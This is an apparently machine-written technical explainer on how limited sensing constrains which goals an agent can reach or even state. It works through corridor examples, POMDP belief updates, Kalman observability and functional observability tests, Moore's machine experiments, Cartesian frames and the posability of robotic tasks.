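# Observability and sensors in goal-directed agents: how limited perception constrains the goals an agent can pursue

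## States, observations and goals

In control theory, robotics and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations, chooses actions and pursues a goal. A robot vacuum cleaner and a person driving in fog are both agents. Their goals concern the world, such as a clean floor or a car in the right lane, but they act on information from sensors that miss most of that world. An agent's environment is partially observable when its current observation does not determine the environment's state. The agent may then be unable to reach some goals, and may reach others without being able to tell that it has. All three fields use much the same model of perception and action to work out which goals are affected in each way.

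### The loop between agent and environment

*A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues, 2023) divides the world into an external system, which is the robot's body and its surroundings, and an internal system, which processes information and makes decisions. The state of the external system describes everything the model includes about the environment at one moment. Because the body is part of the external system, the state includes the agent's own position, and the agent may know as little about its position as about anything else in the state.

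Each state produces an observation through the sensor mapping, the rule that fixes which reading goes with which state. The internal system combines that observation with whatever it has retained from earlier. A policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action, then selects an action, the action changes the state, and the new state produces a new observation. With x for the state, y for the observation, u for the action and ι for the retained information, one turn of the loop is

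y = h(x), ι′ = φ(ι, y), u = π(ι′), x′ = f(x, u).

Only the sensor mapping h and the policy π link the internal system to the external one, so the state x never enters the internal system directly.

Consider an agent in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The state is the cell the agent occupies. The agent's sensor reads "end" in cells 1 and 4 and "middle" in cells 2 and 3. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. It knows all of this, but not which cell it starts in.

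### What a single reading leaves open

The corridor sensor sorts the cells into two groups, {1, 4} and {2, 3}, and a reading identifies only the group. Every noiseless sensor partitions the states this way, with each state in exactly one group. LaValle (2020), in *11.1.1 Sensors*, a section of the textbook *Planning Algorithms*, writes H(y) for the set of states that give the reading y. A sensor with a different reading for every state puts each state in its own group, so its reading identifies the state exactly. A "null" sensor, whose reading never changes, puts all states in a single group. Between these extremes, the groups can differ greatly in size. For example, a sensor that gives only the sign of a whole number puts zero in its own group and all the positive numbers in another.

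A sensor can leave parts of the state unknown even when its readings are accurate. LaValle's 2009 tutorial, *Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces*, gives the example of a sensor pad at the entrance of a parking garage. The pad delivers one bit, usually accurately, but even a better-made pad would not show what kind of car drove over it, how fast or exactly where.

Two states that share a reading are indistinguishable only if no available sequence of actions and observations can tell them apart. Cells 1 and 4 share a reading, but an agent in the corridor can tell them apart in one step.

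### Histories and information states

To work out which states it could be in, an agent needs its history, the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received. The information state is the set of states consistent with that history. LaValle (2020), in *11.2.2 Nondeterministic Information Spaces*, computes this set in two alternating steps. After each action, the agent replaces every state in the set with the states that the action could lead to from there. After each observation, it removes every state that could not have produced the reading.

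In the history "middle, move right, end", the information state starts as {1, 2, 3, 4}. The reading "middle" reduces it to {2, 3}, moving right shifts it to {3, 4}, and the reading "end" rules out cell 3. The agent must be in cell 4, which no single reading could have established. The same procedure locates the agent after the other histories. "Middle, right, middle" leaves only cell 3, "end, right, middle" leaves only cell 2, and "end, right, end" leaves only cell 4, where the wall blocked the agent's move.

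The agent can make this inference only if it knows the map. Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle (2022), in *The Limits of Learning and Planning*, distinguish a model-based history, which the agent can interpret using some knowledge of the possible states, from a model-free one, which is only a string of actions and readings. An agent with no concept of cells cannot infer anything about cell 4 from "middle, right, end". When there is a model, the information state is more practical than the history because histories grow without limit, whereas four cells have only 15 non-empty subsets. The agent can compute the next subset from the current subset, the next action and the next reading.

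Some goals require no memory. In one example from LaValle's *11.3.1 Basic Nondeterministic Examples* (2020), an agent on the number line has to stop at zero and has only the sign sensor. It can use the current reading alone, stepping down if the reading is positive, stepping up if it is negative, and stopping if it is zero. The corridor agent, however, needs memory if its goal is to reach cell 3 and stay there. After "middle, right, middle" it is in cell 3 and should stay, but after "end, right, middle" it is in cell 2 and should move right. The current reading is the same in both cases, so no rule that maps each reading to one fixed action can achieve this goal, but a policy that uses the history, or the information state, can.

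### Belief states and Bayes' update

Suppose next that the corridor sensor is right only 90% of the time, so in an end cell it reads "end" with probability 0.9 and "middle" with probability 0.1, and in a middle cell these probabilities are reversed. Either reading can now occur in any cell, so the agent cannot use a reading to rule out any state. LaValle gives a similar example, in which interference may flip the reading of an odd/even sensor. That sensor is useless if the agent knows only that flips can happen, but it may still be useful if the agent also knows how often they happen.

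To use the information in its history, an agent needs a belief state, which is a probability distribution over states given that history. The agent updates it with Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each state by the probability of the new reading in that state, then dividing by the total so the results sum to one. Suppose a sensor reads "end" with probability 0.9 in each of two end cells and 0.1 in each of two middle cells. If all four cells are equally likely at first, each has probability 0.25. After one "end" reading, each end cell has weight 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 and each middle cell has weight 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The weights total 0.5, so the new belief is 0.45 for each end cell and 0.05 for each middle cell.

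Actions require one more step, in which the agent carries its probabilities along with the possible movements. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write the whole update as

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

Here b is the old belief and b′ the new one, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o once the agent has arrived. The sum does the work that shifting the set did before, and the factor O does the work of striking out. For the history "middle, right, end" the two calculations run in parallel:

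| Step | Information state, perfect sensor | Belief in cells 1, 2, 3, 4, sensor 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Reads "middle" | {2, 3} | 0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 |
| Moves right | {3, 4} | 0, 0.05, 0.45, 0.50 |
| Reads "end" | {4} | 0, 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 |

The noisy sensor leaves a 10% chance that the agent is somewhere other than cell 4. Most of that probability is on cell 3, where the agent would be if the first reading was right and the second wrong.

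Unreliable movement has a similar effect. Kaelbling and colleagues describe another row of four cells, in which the sensor detects only the goal, cell 3, but does so without error. Each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. The agent starts with equal odds on the three other cells. After one move east without finding the goal, it assigns probability 0.10 to cell 1 and 0.45 each to cells 2 and 4. After a second such move, the probability of cell 4 rises to 0.736. Not seeing the goal gives the agent evidence about where it is, but never rules out any of the three cells, because any move may have gone the wrong way.

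An agent that keeps only the most probable state loses track of its uncertainty. After a single noisy "end" reading, for example, cells 1 and 4 tie as the most probable, and an agent that kept only one of them would have no record that it had guessed. The full distribution keeps that information. Kaelbling and colleagues call the distribution a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has computed it correctly, no further detail of the agent's history would tell it more about the current state.

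### The parts of a POMDP

The standard model of acting on hidden states under probability is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A POMDP has six parts:

- S, the set of states (the four cells);
- A, the set of actions (left, right, stay);
- T, the transition probabilities, which in the corridor are all 0 or 1;
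- R(s, a), the reward the agent can expect at once for taking action a in state s;
- Ω, the set of possible observations ("end" and "middle");
- O, the observation probabilities, here 0.9 and 0.1.

An observation follows each action, so the first reading in the corridor fits this pattern if the agent's first action is to stay put. Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which maps beliefs to actions. They do not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. In the corridor, the step to the right moved the agent and also revealed its location.

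The ideas behind the model developed over about four decades. In 1960 Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, defined the state of a system as the smallest collection of numbers needed at one moment to predict its later behaviour, and distinguished it from the outputs, which an engineer can measure directly. He called a system completely observable if output measurements over a finite time determine all of its state variables, and gave an algebraic test for linear systems. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, then showed that the relation between inputs and outputs fixes only the part of a linear system that is both observable and controllable. Åström introduced chance in an IBM technical paper of 1964 and in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), one of two works that Kaelbling and colleagues cite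 for the sufficiency of the belief state. Operations researchers developed the approach further. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, for instance, applies it to maintaining a machine whose internal condition can be inferred only from outputs that depend on it probabilistically. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, applied the method to planning in AI, and the 1998 paper followed. LaValle (2020), in *Further Reading*, notes that the observability problem in control theory also leads to information states, and Sakcak and colleagues trace the use of such states in robot planning to von Neumann's work on games with hidden information.

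### Three ways to express a goal

A goal can be a set of states to reach, a condition on whole trajectories, or a reward to maximize. In the versions below, each is defined in terms of states rather than sensor readings, so the agent has to work out how its readings relate to the goal.

When the goal is a set of states, such as {4}, LaValle counts it as met only when the information state lies wholly inside that set, which guarantees that the true state does too. An agent that starts in cell 4 and reads "end" has the information state {1, 4}, so it has not yet met the goal even though it is in the right cell. For belief states, LaValle (2020), in *12.1.1 The Information Space as a Big State Space*, suggests a threshold, such as 98% certainty. The noisy history above ends with 90% belief in cell 4. One more move to the right raises that to 99%, even before the next reading, because the agent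 will now be in cell 4 whether it was in cell 3 or cell 4 before.

Other goals, such as "visit cell 1 and later cell 4", are conditions on the trajectory, the sequence of states the environment passes through. The current information state may not be enough to determine whether such a goal has been met. An agent with a perfect sensor and the history "end, right, end" has been in cell 4 the whole time, while one with the history "end, right, middle, right, middle, right, end" has walked the corridor from cell 1 to cell 4. Both have the information state {4}, but only the second has met the goal. The usual solution is to add information to the state, in this case a marker for whether the agent has been in cell 1, so that the goal is again a set of states to reach.

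A reward assigns outcomes a numerical value instead of classing them only as successes or failures. The agent maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose staying in cell 4 earns 1 per step and staying anywhere else earns nothing. After one noisy "end" reading, the agent weights those rewards by its belief about where it is and expects 0.45 from staying put for the next step. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that this appears to reward the agent for merely believing it is in a good state, but they reply that the belief comes from a correct model, so the figure equals the true expected reward. They are right, but an agent with a wrong model of its sensor loses that guarantee. The definition of a POMDP also does not require the reward to be among the agent's observations.

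Rewards and costs are harder to handle when the agent knows only a set of possible states. LaValle warns that adding up the worst cost at each step is too pessimistic, since the worst cases may lie on different paths. Suppose cells 2 and 4 each cost 1 to occupy, and the information state goes from {2, 3} to {3, 4} as the agent moves right. The worst cost is 1 at each step, which adds up to 2. But the agent moved either from 2 to 3 or from 3 to 4, and each path has a total cost of 1.

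Some goals stated in one of the three forms can be converted to another. Kaelbling and colleagues describe conversions in both directions between goal sets and rewards, for problems that are fully observable or have a fixed number of steps. To convert a goal set, a designer constructs a reward whose maximization also maximizes the probability of reaching the set. To convert a reward, the designer gives the process a small chance of ending at each step and redirects part of that chance to a goal state, in proportion to the reward earned. They do not state these conversions for partially observable tasks with no time limit. Kaelbling and colleagues also cite work by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove that turns some conditions on whole sequences into reward problems.

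## Which states an agent can tell apart

The corridor agent could find its cell after a single step, as listing the four cells confirms. A cart's position and speed vary continuously, so nobody can check its states one by one. An engineer choosing a sensor for the cart needs a test that works on the equations of motion. Kalman gave one for linear systems in 1960. Automata theory already had its own definition of observability for machines with finitely many states. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are in general, added another in 2020 that starts from what an agent can do with information. The definitions disagree about some very simple agents, including one that receives a signal but cannot respond to it.

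### The rank test for linear systems

In a linear system the state is a list x of n numbers, and both its rate of change and the sensor's readings are weighted sums:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx.

Here u is the action, and A, B and C are matrices of fixed weights, with C as the sensor mapping. For example, a cart on a level, frictionless track has position p and velocity v as its state and a push u as its only action. Then dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u, so A has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0).

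The current reading gives the agent Cx. The agent can also measure how fast the reading changes and subtract the effect of its own pushes, which leaves CAx. The rate of change of that quantity gives CA²x, and so on. In a set of lecture notes, Yadav, in *Output feedback control, Observability and observer design*, stacks the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ into an observability matrix O. The agent can work out its starting state if and only if O has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent, with none a weighted sum of the others. Further derivatives add nothing, because CAⁿ is always a weighted sum of the rows before it. For the cart n is 2, so O has only the rows C and CA:

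| The sensor reads | C | CA | Rank of O | What the agent can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| position | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | position and velocity |
| position plus velocity | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 | position and velocity |
| velocity | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | velocity only |

With the position sensor, the agent can work out the cart's velocity by comparing readings. If the cart moves from 3 metres to 5 metres in one second without being pushed, its velocity is 2 metres per second. If a steady push added 1 metre per second to the velocity during that second, the push accounts for half a metre of the movement, so the starting velocity was 1.5 metres per second. Course notes from Stanford give the same calculation for any observable linear system in discrete time, subtracting the known contribution of the actions from the readings and then solving for the starting state. In these systems, the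 choice of actions therefore doesn't affect which states the agent can tell apart.

The cart's position does not affect its velocity, so a velocity sensor's readings do not depend on where the cart is. If one cart starts at the origin and another starts 5 metres to its right, with the same velocity and the same pushes, their readings will always be identical. Hogg (2025), in *Advanced Control Systems*, gives the general rule that two states are indistinguishable exactly when O maps their difference to zero. For the velocity sensor, this holds for any two states that differ only in position. If the agent could start anywhere on the track, its information state always contains every position on the track.

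An agent with this sensor and an unknown starting point cannot guarantee that it will stop at the origin. The two carts always have the same history, so any policy pushes them the same way and they stay 5 metres apart. At most one of them can stop at the origin. More time or computing power would not help, but knowing the starting point would, because the agent could then track its position by adding up its velocity readings. A wall at a known place would also help, because the velocity would change abruptly when the cart hit it. However, a cart that can hit walls is not a linear system, so the rank test does not apply to it.

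By Kalman's 1963 theorem, an outside observer who had only a record of pushes on the cart and its velocity readings would reconstruct a system with one variable, velocity, and would have no reason to include position.

A sensor that passes the rank test may still need some processing before its readings are useful. Yadav begins with a cart that has a position sensor and follows the rule u = −p, which pushes it toward the origin in proportion to its distance. If it starts at rest 1 metre away, it reaches the origin at full speed, overshoots by 1 metre, and goes on swinging back and forth forever. To stop at the origin the agent has to brake, and for that it needs the velocity. It can estimate the velocity with an observer, a simulated copy of the cart that it corrects whenever the copy's predicted reading differs from the real one:

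dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂).

Here x̂ is the estimate and L holds the correction weights. The estimation error e = x − x̂ obeys de/dt = (A − LC)e. With the position sensor and L = (5, 6), the error decays at the two rates Yadav chooses, exp(−2t) and exp(−3t). With the velocity sensor, no choice of L makes the whole error decay to zero. The agent can drive its velocity error to zero, but the position error then stays constant. Kalman proved in 1960 that for an observable system with regularly spaced readings, a corrected copy of this kind can give the exact state after at most n readings, and that no other scheme is faster.

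Timing can matter as much as the choice of sensor. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a particle that oscillates with angular frequency ω while a sensor samples its position every Δ seconds. If the particle starts at p₀ with velocity v₀, the second reading is

p₁ = cos(ωΔ) p₀ + (1/ω) sin(ωΔ) v₀.

One reading gives no information about the velocity. Two readings taken Δ apart determine it, unless Δ is a whole multiple of half the oscillation period. In that case sin(ωΔ) is zero, so the velocity doesn't affect the readings, and every later reading equals the first or its negative.

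The rank test gives only a yes or a no, so it does not show when a system is barely observable. With ω = 1 and Δ = 3.1, just short of the half period of 3.14, the particle is observable. But sin(ωΔ) is about 0.04, so an error of 1 millimetre in the second reading causes an error of 24 millimetres per second in the estimated velocity.

### Recovering only the goal variable

Many goals concern only part of the state. If the goal is to stop the cart anywhere on the track, the velocity sensor is enough. Kalman's 1960 definition already allowed for this. It applied to one weighted sum of the state variables at a time, and a system counted as completely observable only if every such sum was observable. Control theorists now use the term functional observability when they care about particular sums and not the whole state. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests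 for functional observability and output controllability*, define it for a target z = Fx, where the rows of F pick out the quantities of interest. The system is functionally observable if the actions and readings over some finite time always determine the starting value of z. This is the case if and only if

rank [O; F] = rank O,

where [O; F] is the matrix O with the rows of F added underneath. The rank stays the same only if each row of F is a weighted sum of rows of O, so that the agent can compute z from quantities it can already recover. When F picks out every state variable, the condition reduces to the ordinary rank test.

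The target can be a quantity that the sensor does not measure. If the cart is on a slope of unknown steepness, the state can include the constant acceleration g that the slope causes, so that dp/dt = v, dv/dt = g + u and dg/dt = 0. With a velocity sensor, O has the rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Its rank is 2, but the agent would need rank 3 to recover the full state. Adding the row (0, 0, 1), for the slope, leaves the rank at 2, while adding (1, 0, 0), for position, raises it to 3. The agent can therefore work out the steepness from changes in velocity that its own pushes did not cause, and can hold the cart still against the slope, but it cannot work out the cart's position.

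For the full state, engineers often replace the rank test with the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus test, which avoids computing powers of A. It checks the rank of λI − A stacked on C for each eigenvalue λ of A. The corresponding shortcut for a target can give the wrong answer. Montanari and colleagues give a counterexample with the same matrix A as the cart on the slope. In terms of the cart, the sensor reads only the slope and the target is velocity. The slope does not determine the cart's initial velocity, so the condition on O correctly fails, but the shortcut test passes. The shortcut gives the right answer when A is diagonalizable, and their paper extends that guarantee to a wider class of systems.

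In large networks, functional observability can greatly reduce the sensing and computation an agent needs. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a system of ten variables and sensors on variables 5 and 8. O has rank 9 because variable 9 doesn't influence either sensor, even indirectly. Variable 10, the target, does influence a sensor, so an agent can recover it. The paper also proves that in networks where every target variable affects its own rate of change, a chain of influence from each target to some sensor is enough to make the targets recoverable for almost any choice of numerical weights.

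They also compare estimator sizes. In a similar network where the whole state is observable, a standard estimator has to track all eight unmeasured variables, while one built only for the target has to track two quantities. If one of the two sensors is removed, the target can still be recovered, but its estimator has to track seven quantities. Their applications include detecting falsified measurements in power grids and estimating infection rates in areas with little testing. *Complete Characterization of Minimum-Order Functional Observers from Darouach to Luenberger* (2026) starts from an equivalent rank condition and works out how small such an estimator can be.

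All these tests assume that the agent knows every input to the system. If wind pushes the cart, the agent cannot subtract its effect. A sensor that reads position plus velocity passes the ordinary rank test. But suppose the cart starts 1 metre from the origin, moving toward it at 1 metre per second, and the wind slows it so that p = exp(−t) and v = −exp(−t). The sensor then reads zero throughout, as it would for a cart standing at the origin. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) analyses such zero-output trajectories and derives a rank condition for recovering a target despite unknown inputs. It also covers a weaker property, detectability, which requires only that the estimate approach the target over time. The windblown cart has this property, because an agent that assumed the cart was at the origin would be wrong at first, but its error would shrink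 toward zero.

Functional observability also applies to nonlinear systems. *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (2025) defines a target as observable if two different values of the target can never produce the same readings.

### Experiments that destroy evidence

In a linear system, one stretch of readings separates all the distinguishable states, whatever the agent does in the meantime. Edward Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) showed that this is not true of all finite machines. In Moore's thought experiments, an experimenter knows a machine's complete transition table, chooses its inputs and sees its outputs, but does not know its starting state. One of the machines has four states and two inputs. We can picture the inputs as buttons labelled 0 and 1, and the output as a lamp that lights only in state 4.

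| State | Lamp | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

The agent can tell any two of these states apart. The lamp immediately separates state 4 from the others. Pressing button 0 lights the lamp from states 1 and 3 but not from state 2, so it separates state 2 from both. Pressing button 1 lights the lamp from state 3 but not from state 1, so it separates those two.

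But suppose the lamp is off and the experimenter wants to know whether the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3. If the first press is button 0, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4. The lamp behaves the same way in both cases, and no later press can show which state the machine started in. If the first press is button 1, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3, and they can't be told apart either. Each first press merges two states that the other would have distinguished, so no experiment on a single copy of the machine is sure to identify the starting state. Moore compared this result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. An experimenter with two copies in the same starting state could identify it by pressing button 0 on one and button 1 on the other.

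States can also merge in the corridor, since an agent that moves right from either cell 3 or cell 4 ends up in cell 4. The agent can still tell where it started, because the sensor read "middle" in cell 3 or "end" in cell 4 before the move. Merging loses information only when it happens before the readings have differed.

An agent can pursue most goals without the information that Moore's experimenter loses about the machine's starting state. If the lamp is off and the experimenter presses button 0, the machine is now in state 4 if the lamp lights and in state 1 if it stays dark, so the experimenter knows the present state either way. Moore proved that if every pair of a machine's n states is distinguishable, some experiment with at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs reveals the state the machine ends in. An agent can then steer the machine from that state. The loss matters if the goal concerns the past,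 as when an agent has to report which state it found the machine in and cannot guarantee a correct answer.

### Observation as the ability to act on a fact

Unlike the rank test and Moore's experiments, which both begin with a sensor, Garrabrant (2020) defines observation without one in *Cartesian Frames*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a rule that gives the world a · e that results from option a in environment e. For an agent that acts over time, an option is a whole policy and a world is a whole course of events. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, compare a frame to a decision theory matrix, with a row for each option and a column for each environment.

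In the talk's main example, an agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella on a day that may be rainy or sunny. It has all four options below if it learns the weather before deciding, but only the first two if it doesn't.

| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
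| Carry it only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

A fact S is the set of worlds in which it is true. The agent can ensure S if at least one row lies entirely inside S, so S is then a reachable goal. The agent can prevent S if at least one row lies entirely outside S, and it controls S if it can do both. For example, both agents control whether they have an umbrella, but not the weather.

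An agent observes S if, for any two of its options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option that matches a₀ wherever S is true and a₁ wherever S is false. The uninformed agent does not observe rain, because it cannot combine its two options into "carry it if it rains, otherwise leave it". The informed agent observes rain, because the table contains every such combination of its rows. Only the informed agent can therefore ensure that it reaches the goal of having an umbrella if and only if it rains.

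An agent can sometimes achieve a goal that depends on a fact without observing that fact in this sense. Suppose the uninformed agent can also ask a neighbour to bring an umbrella if it rains. The agent can now ensure that it has an umbrella exactly when it rains, but it still does not observe rain, because it has no way to ensure that it has one exactly when it does not rain.

Garrabrant (2020) proves an equivalence between this definition and a second one in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*. Under the second definition, an agent observes S if it is equivalent to a pair of agents, one choosing what to do when promised that S is true and the other when promised that S is false. The informed agent divides into one agent for rain and one for sun, each with two choices, which combine to give the four rows of the table.

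### Why no fact is both observable and controllable

Garrabrant uses these definitions to prove that an agent cannot both observe and control the same fact, provided there is at least one possible environment. Suppose an agent could both observe and control a fact S. Since it controls S, it has an option a₁ that ensures S and an option a₀ that prevents S. Since it observes S, it also has an option a that follows the policy "do a₀ if S, do a₁ if not S". Now take any environment e and consider the world a · e.

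- If S is true in that world, then a · e is the same world as a₀ · e. But a₀ prevents S, so S is false.
- If S is false in that world, then a · e is the same world as a₁ · e. But a₁ ensures S, so S is true.

Option a cannot exist because it would have to prevent S if S is true and bring S about if S is false, and both cases lead to a contradiction.

The argument uses only one environment, so it also proves that the agent does not observe S if its choice affects whether S is true in even one environment. In the table, an observable fact must therefore be true in every cell of a column or in none. Rain meets this condition, but having an umbrella does not. As a result, an agent can ensure an observable fact only if that fact is true in every world the frame allows.

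A thermostat is not a counterexample, because it observes the temperature at one time and controls it at a later time. A world is a whole course of events, so the temperatures at 3:00 and 3:10 are separate facts about it. Suppose the room may be cold or warm at 3:00, and will be warm at 3:10 if the heater runs and cold if it does not. The thermostat then has the same four options as the informed agent, with the heater in place of the umbrella. It observes whether the room is cold at 3:00, which it can no longer change. It controls whether the room is warm at 3:10, but it cannot base its choice on that temperature, which results from the choice. To observe and control the same fact, it would need an option that makes the room warm at 3:10 if and only if the room is cold at 3:10, which is impossible.

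At 3:10 the thermostat takes another reading and chooses again, this time from options that cover only what it does from then on. Relative to those options, the temperature at 3:10 is observable but no longer controllable. The theorem therefore does not prevent an agent from checking afterwards whether it has succeeded.

The same distinction explains how a cart with a position sensor can be both completely observable and completely controllable in Kalman's sense, where observability concerns the state at the start of a series of readings and controllability the state at the end of a series of pushes.

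### Signals an agent cannot use

A passenger who can read the cart's position but cannot push it can still work out both position and velocity, because the rank test uses only A and C, and removing the motor changes only B. In Moore's setting, an agent that loses the ability to act can also lose information. Someone who can see the lamp but can press only button 0 will never tell state 1 from state 3, because only button 1 separates them.

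Under Garrabrant's definition, an agent that cannot respond to a fact may or may not observe it, depending on why it cannot respond. An agent that hears about the weather only after committing to carry or leave the umbrella has the same two options as the uninformed agent, so it does not observe rain even though it hears that it is raining. An agent with only one option, such as the passenger, observes every fact, even if no signal ever reaches it. Any conditional policy it could form amounts to "do a if S, otherwise do a", which it can always carry out.

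One of Garrabrant's examples adds a third environment to the informed agent's table, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every option leads to the same world in that environment, so the agent counts as observing the meteor. It also no longer controls whether it has an umbrella, because no option ensures that it has one if the meteor strikes.

The definition credits an agent with observing facts that could make no difference to its choices. This does no harm when the question is what the agent can bring about, but it would be absurd as an account of what the agent knows. The rank test or Moore's experiments are a better guide to that. The definition also correctly treats a signal that arrives too late as no help.

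None of these definitions measures how useful an imperfect signal is. An agent that hears a forecast in time to act on it, where the forecast is right 90% of the time, observes the forecast but not the rain, because it has no option that gives it an umbrella exactly when it rains. The same is true if the forecast is right only half the time, although the agent would get wet far more often.

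## Which goals can be stated in terms of what an agent perceives

A designer who wants a robot to visit the left end of a corridor can phrase the instruction in terms of the robot's position, its history of actions and readings, or what it knows. In *Limits of Specifiability for Sensor-Based Robotic Planning Tasks*, Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025) ask which tasks can be stated in each way, leaving aside whether any policy could carry them out. They find that some tasks make sense only as statements about position, and others only as statements about readings.

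### A test for stating a task

Sakçak and colleagues start from a trace, the complete record of one endless run:

(x₁, u₁, y₁, x₂, u₂, y₂, …).

Here x₁ is the starting state, u₁ is the first action, x₂ is the state it leads to, and y₁ is the reading the robot gets on arriving there. A task is a set of traces, the ones that count as successes. A designer can describe that set in any of three vocabularies, each of which keeps only part of the information in a trace:

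- the states x₁, x₂, and so on;
- the actions and observations u₁, y₁, u₂, y₂, and so on;
- the information states that the robot would compute from its history.

A task is posable in a vocabulary if discarding everything else never makes a success look the same as a failure. If T is the task and c is the operation of discarding, the condition is

c⁻¹(c(T)) = T.

Let T be the set of traces that achieve the goal, and let c map each trace to what the agent perceives of it. Then c⁻¹(c(T)) is the set of all possible traces that look the same to the agent as some successful trace. If this set contains any failures, no description in terms of what the agent perceives can separate the successes from the failures.

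In the four-cell corridor, for example, the goal "move right at least once" can be stated in terms of actions and observations but not in terms of states. A robot in cell 4 that pushes right against the wall passes through the same states as a robot that stays put, but only the robot that pushed has achieved the goal.

### Ten cells, with and without a sensor

The paper's main example is a corridor of ten cells. A robot can move left or right, may start in any cell, and has no sensor. Its task is to visit cell 1, at the far left.

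The task of visiting cell 1 can be stated in terms of states, since the sequence of cells either includes cell 1 or does not, but it cannot be stated in terms of actions and observations. A robot that moves right forever has visited cell 1 if it started there, but not if it started in cell 2, and its history is the same in both cases. Its information states are also the same, because the robot computes them from its history. The designer therefore cannot state the task in terms of anything the robot perceives or knows, even though nine moves to the left would accomplish it from any starting cell.

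If the robot starts outside cell 1 and has a goal detector that fires whenever it arrives in cell 1 and never anywhere else, the task can now be stated in all three vocabularies. The robot has visited cell 1 exactly when the detector has fired, and exactly when the robot's information state has at some point been {1}.

Sakçak and colleagues also describe a robot in the same corridor whose sensor measures the distance to the left-hand wall but sometimes gives it the wrong sign. In cell 7 it may read 7 or −7. The task is to obtain at least one negative reading, which a technician might want in order to confirm the fault. Whether this has happened can be determined from the history but not from the states, because either sign can occur in any cell. The information states don't help either, because both 7 and −7 mean that the robot is in cell 7, so its information state is {7} in both cases.

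### Narrowing a task until the history settles it

If a task fails the test, its designer can look for a narrower one that passes. For the robot without a sensor, this means removing from "visit cell 1" every trace that has the same history as a failed one. The remaining traces form the largest part of the task that can be posed in terms of actions and observations. They are the runs whose moves would take the robot to cell 1 even from cell 10. Nine moves left in a row are enough, but a run that starts in cell 1 and goes right forever no longer counts.

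Control theorists had already developed a similar test for supervisory control, in which a supervisor observes some of the events in a plant and disables certain events to keep the plant within a specification. *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2019) gives a condition called normality, which it credits to Lin and Wonham (1988):

K̄ = P⁻¹[P(K̄)] ∩ L(G).

Here K̄ contains the permitted sequences of events and all their beginnings, P erases the events that the supervisor cannot observe, and L(G) contains every sequence the plant can produce. The condition has the same form as the test for posability. It holds if no permitted sequence looks the same to the supervisor as a forbidden one.

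Supervisory control also has a weaker condition than normality, called observability, which is different from Kalman's observability. It requires only that the supervisor never needs to make different decisions after sequences that look the same. *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2023) explains that some supervisor can enforce a specification if the specification is observable and controllable, provided the designer can choose which sequences count as complete. A supervisor may therefore be able to enforce a specification even if it can't tell permitted sequences from forbidden ones. Designers still use normality because it is easier to work with. Every specification has a largest normal part, but it may have no largest observable part, because two observable specifications can combine into one that is not observable.

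### Eventually, always and what the robot knows

Sakçak and colleagues write tasks in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "Eventually p" means p is true now or at some later moment, and "always p" means p is true now and at every later moment. The order of these operators matters when a formula combines them. "Eventually always p" means p stays true from some moment on, while "always eventually p" allows p to become false any number of times, as long as it always becomes true again.

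The same formula can mean different things in different vocabularies. The proposition "cell 1" is true in the state vocabulary when the robot is in cell 1, and in the information-state vocabulary when the robot could be in cell 1, given its history. Suppose the robot without a sensor starts in cell 2 and moves right forever. "Eventually cell 1" is false of its states but true of its information states from the start, because the robot could have started in cell 1.

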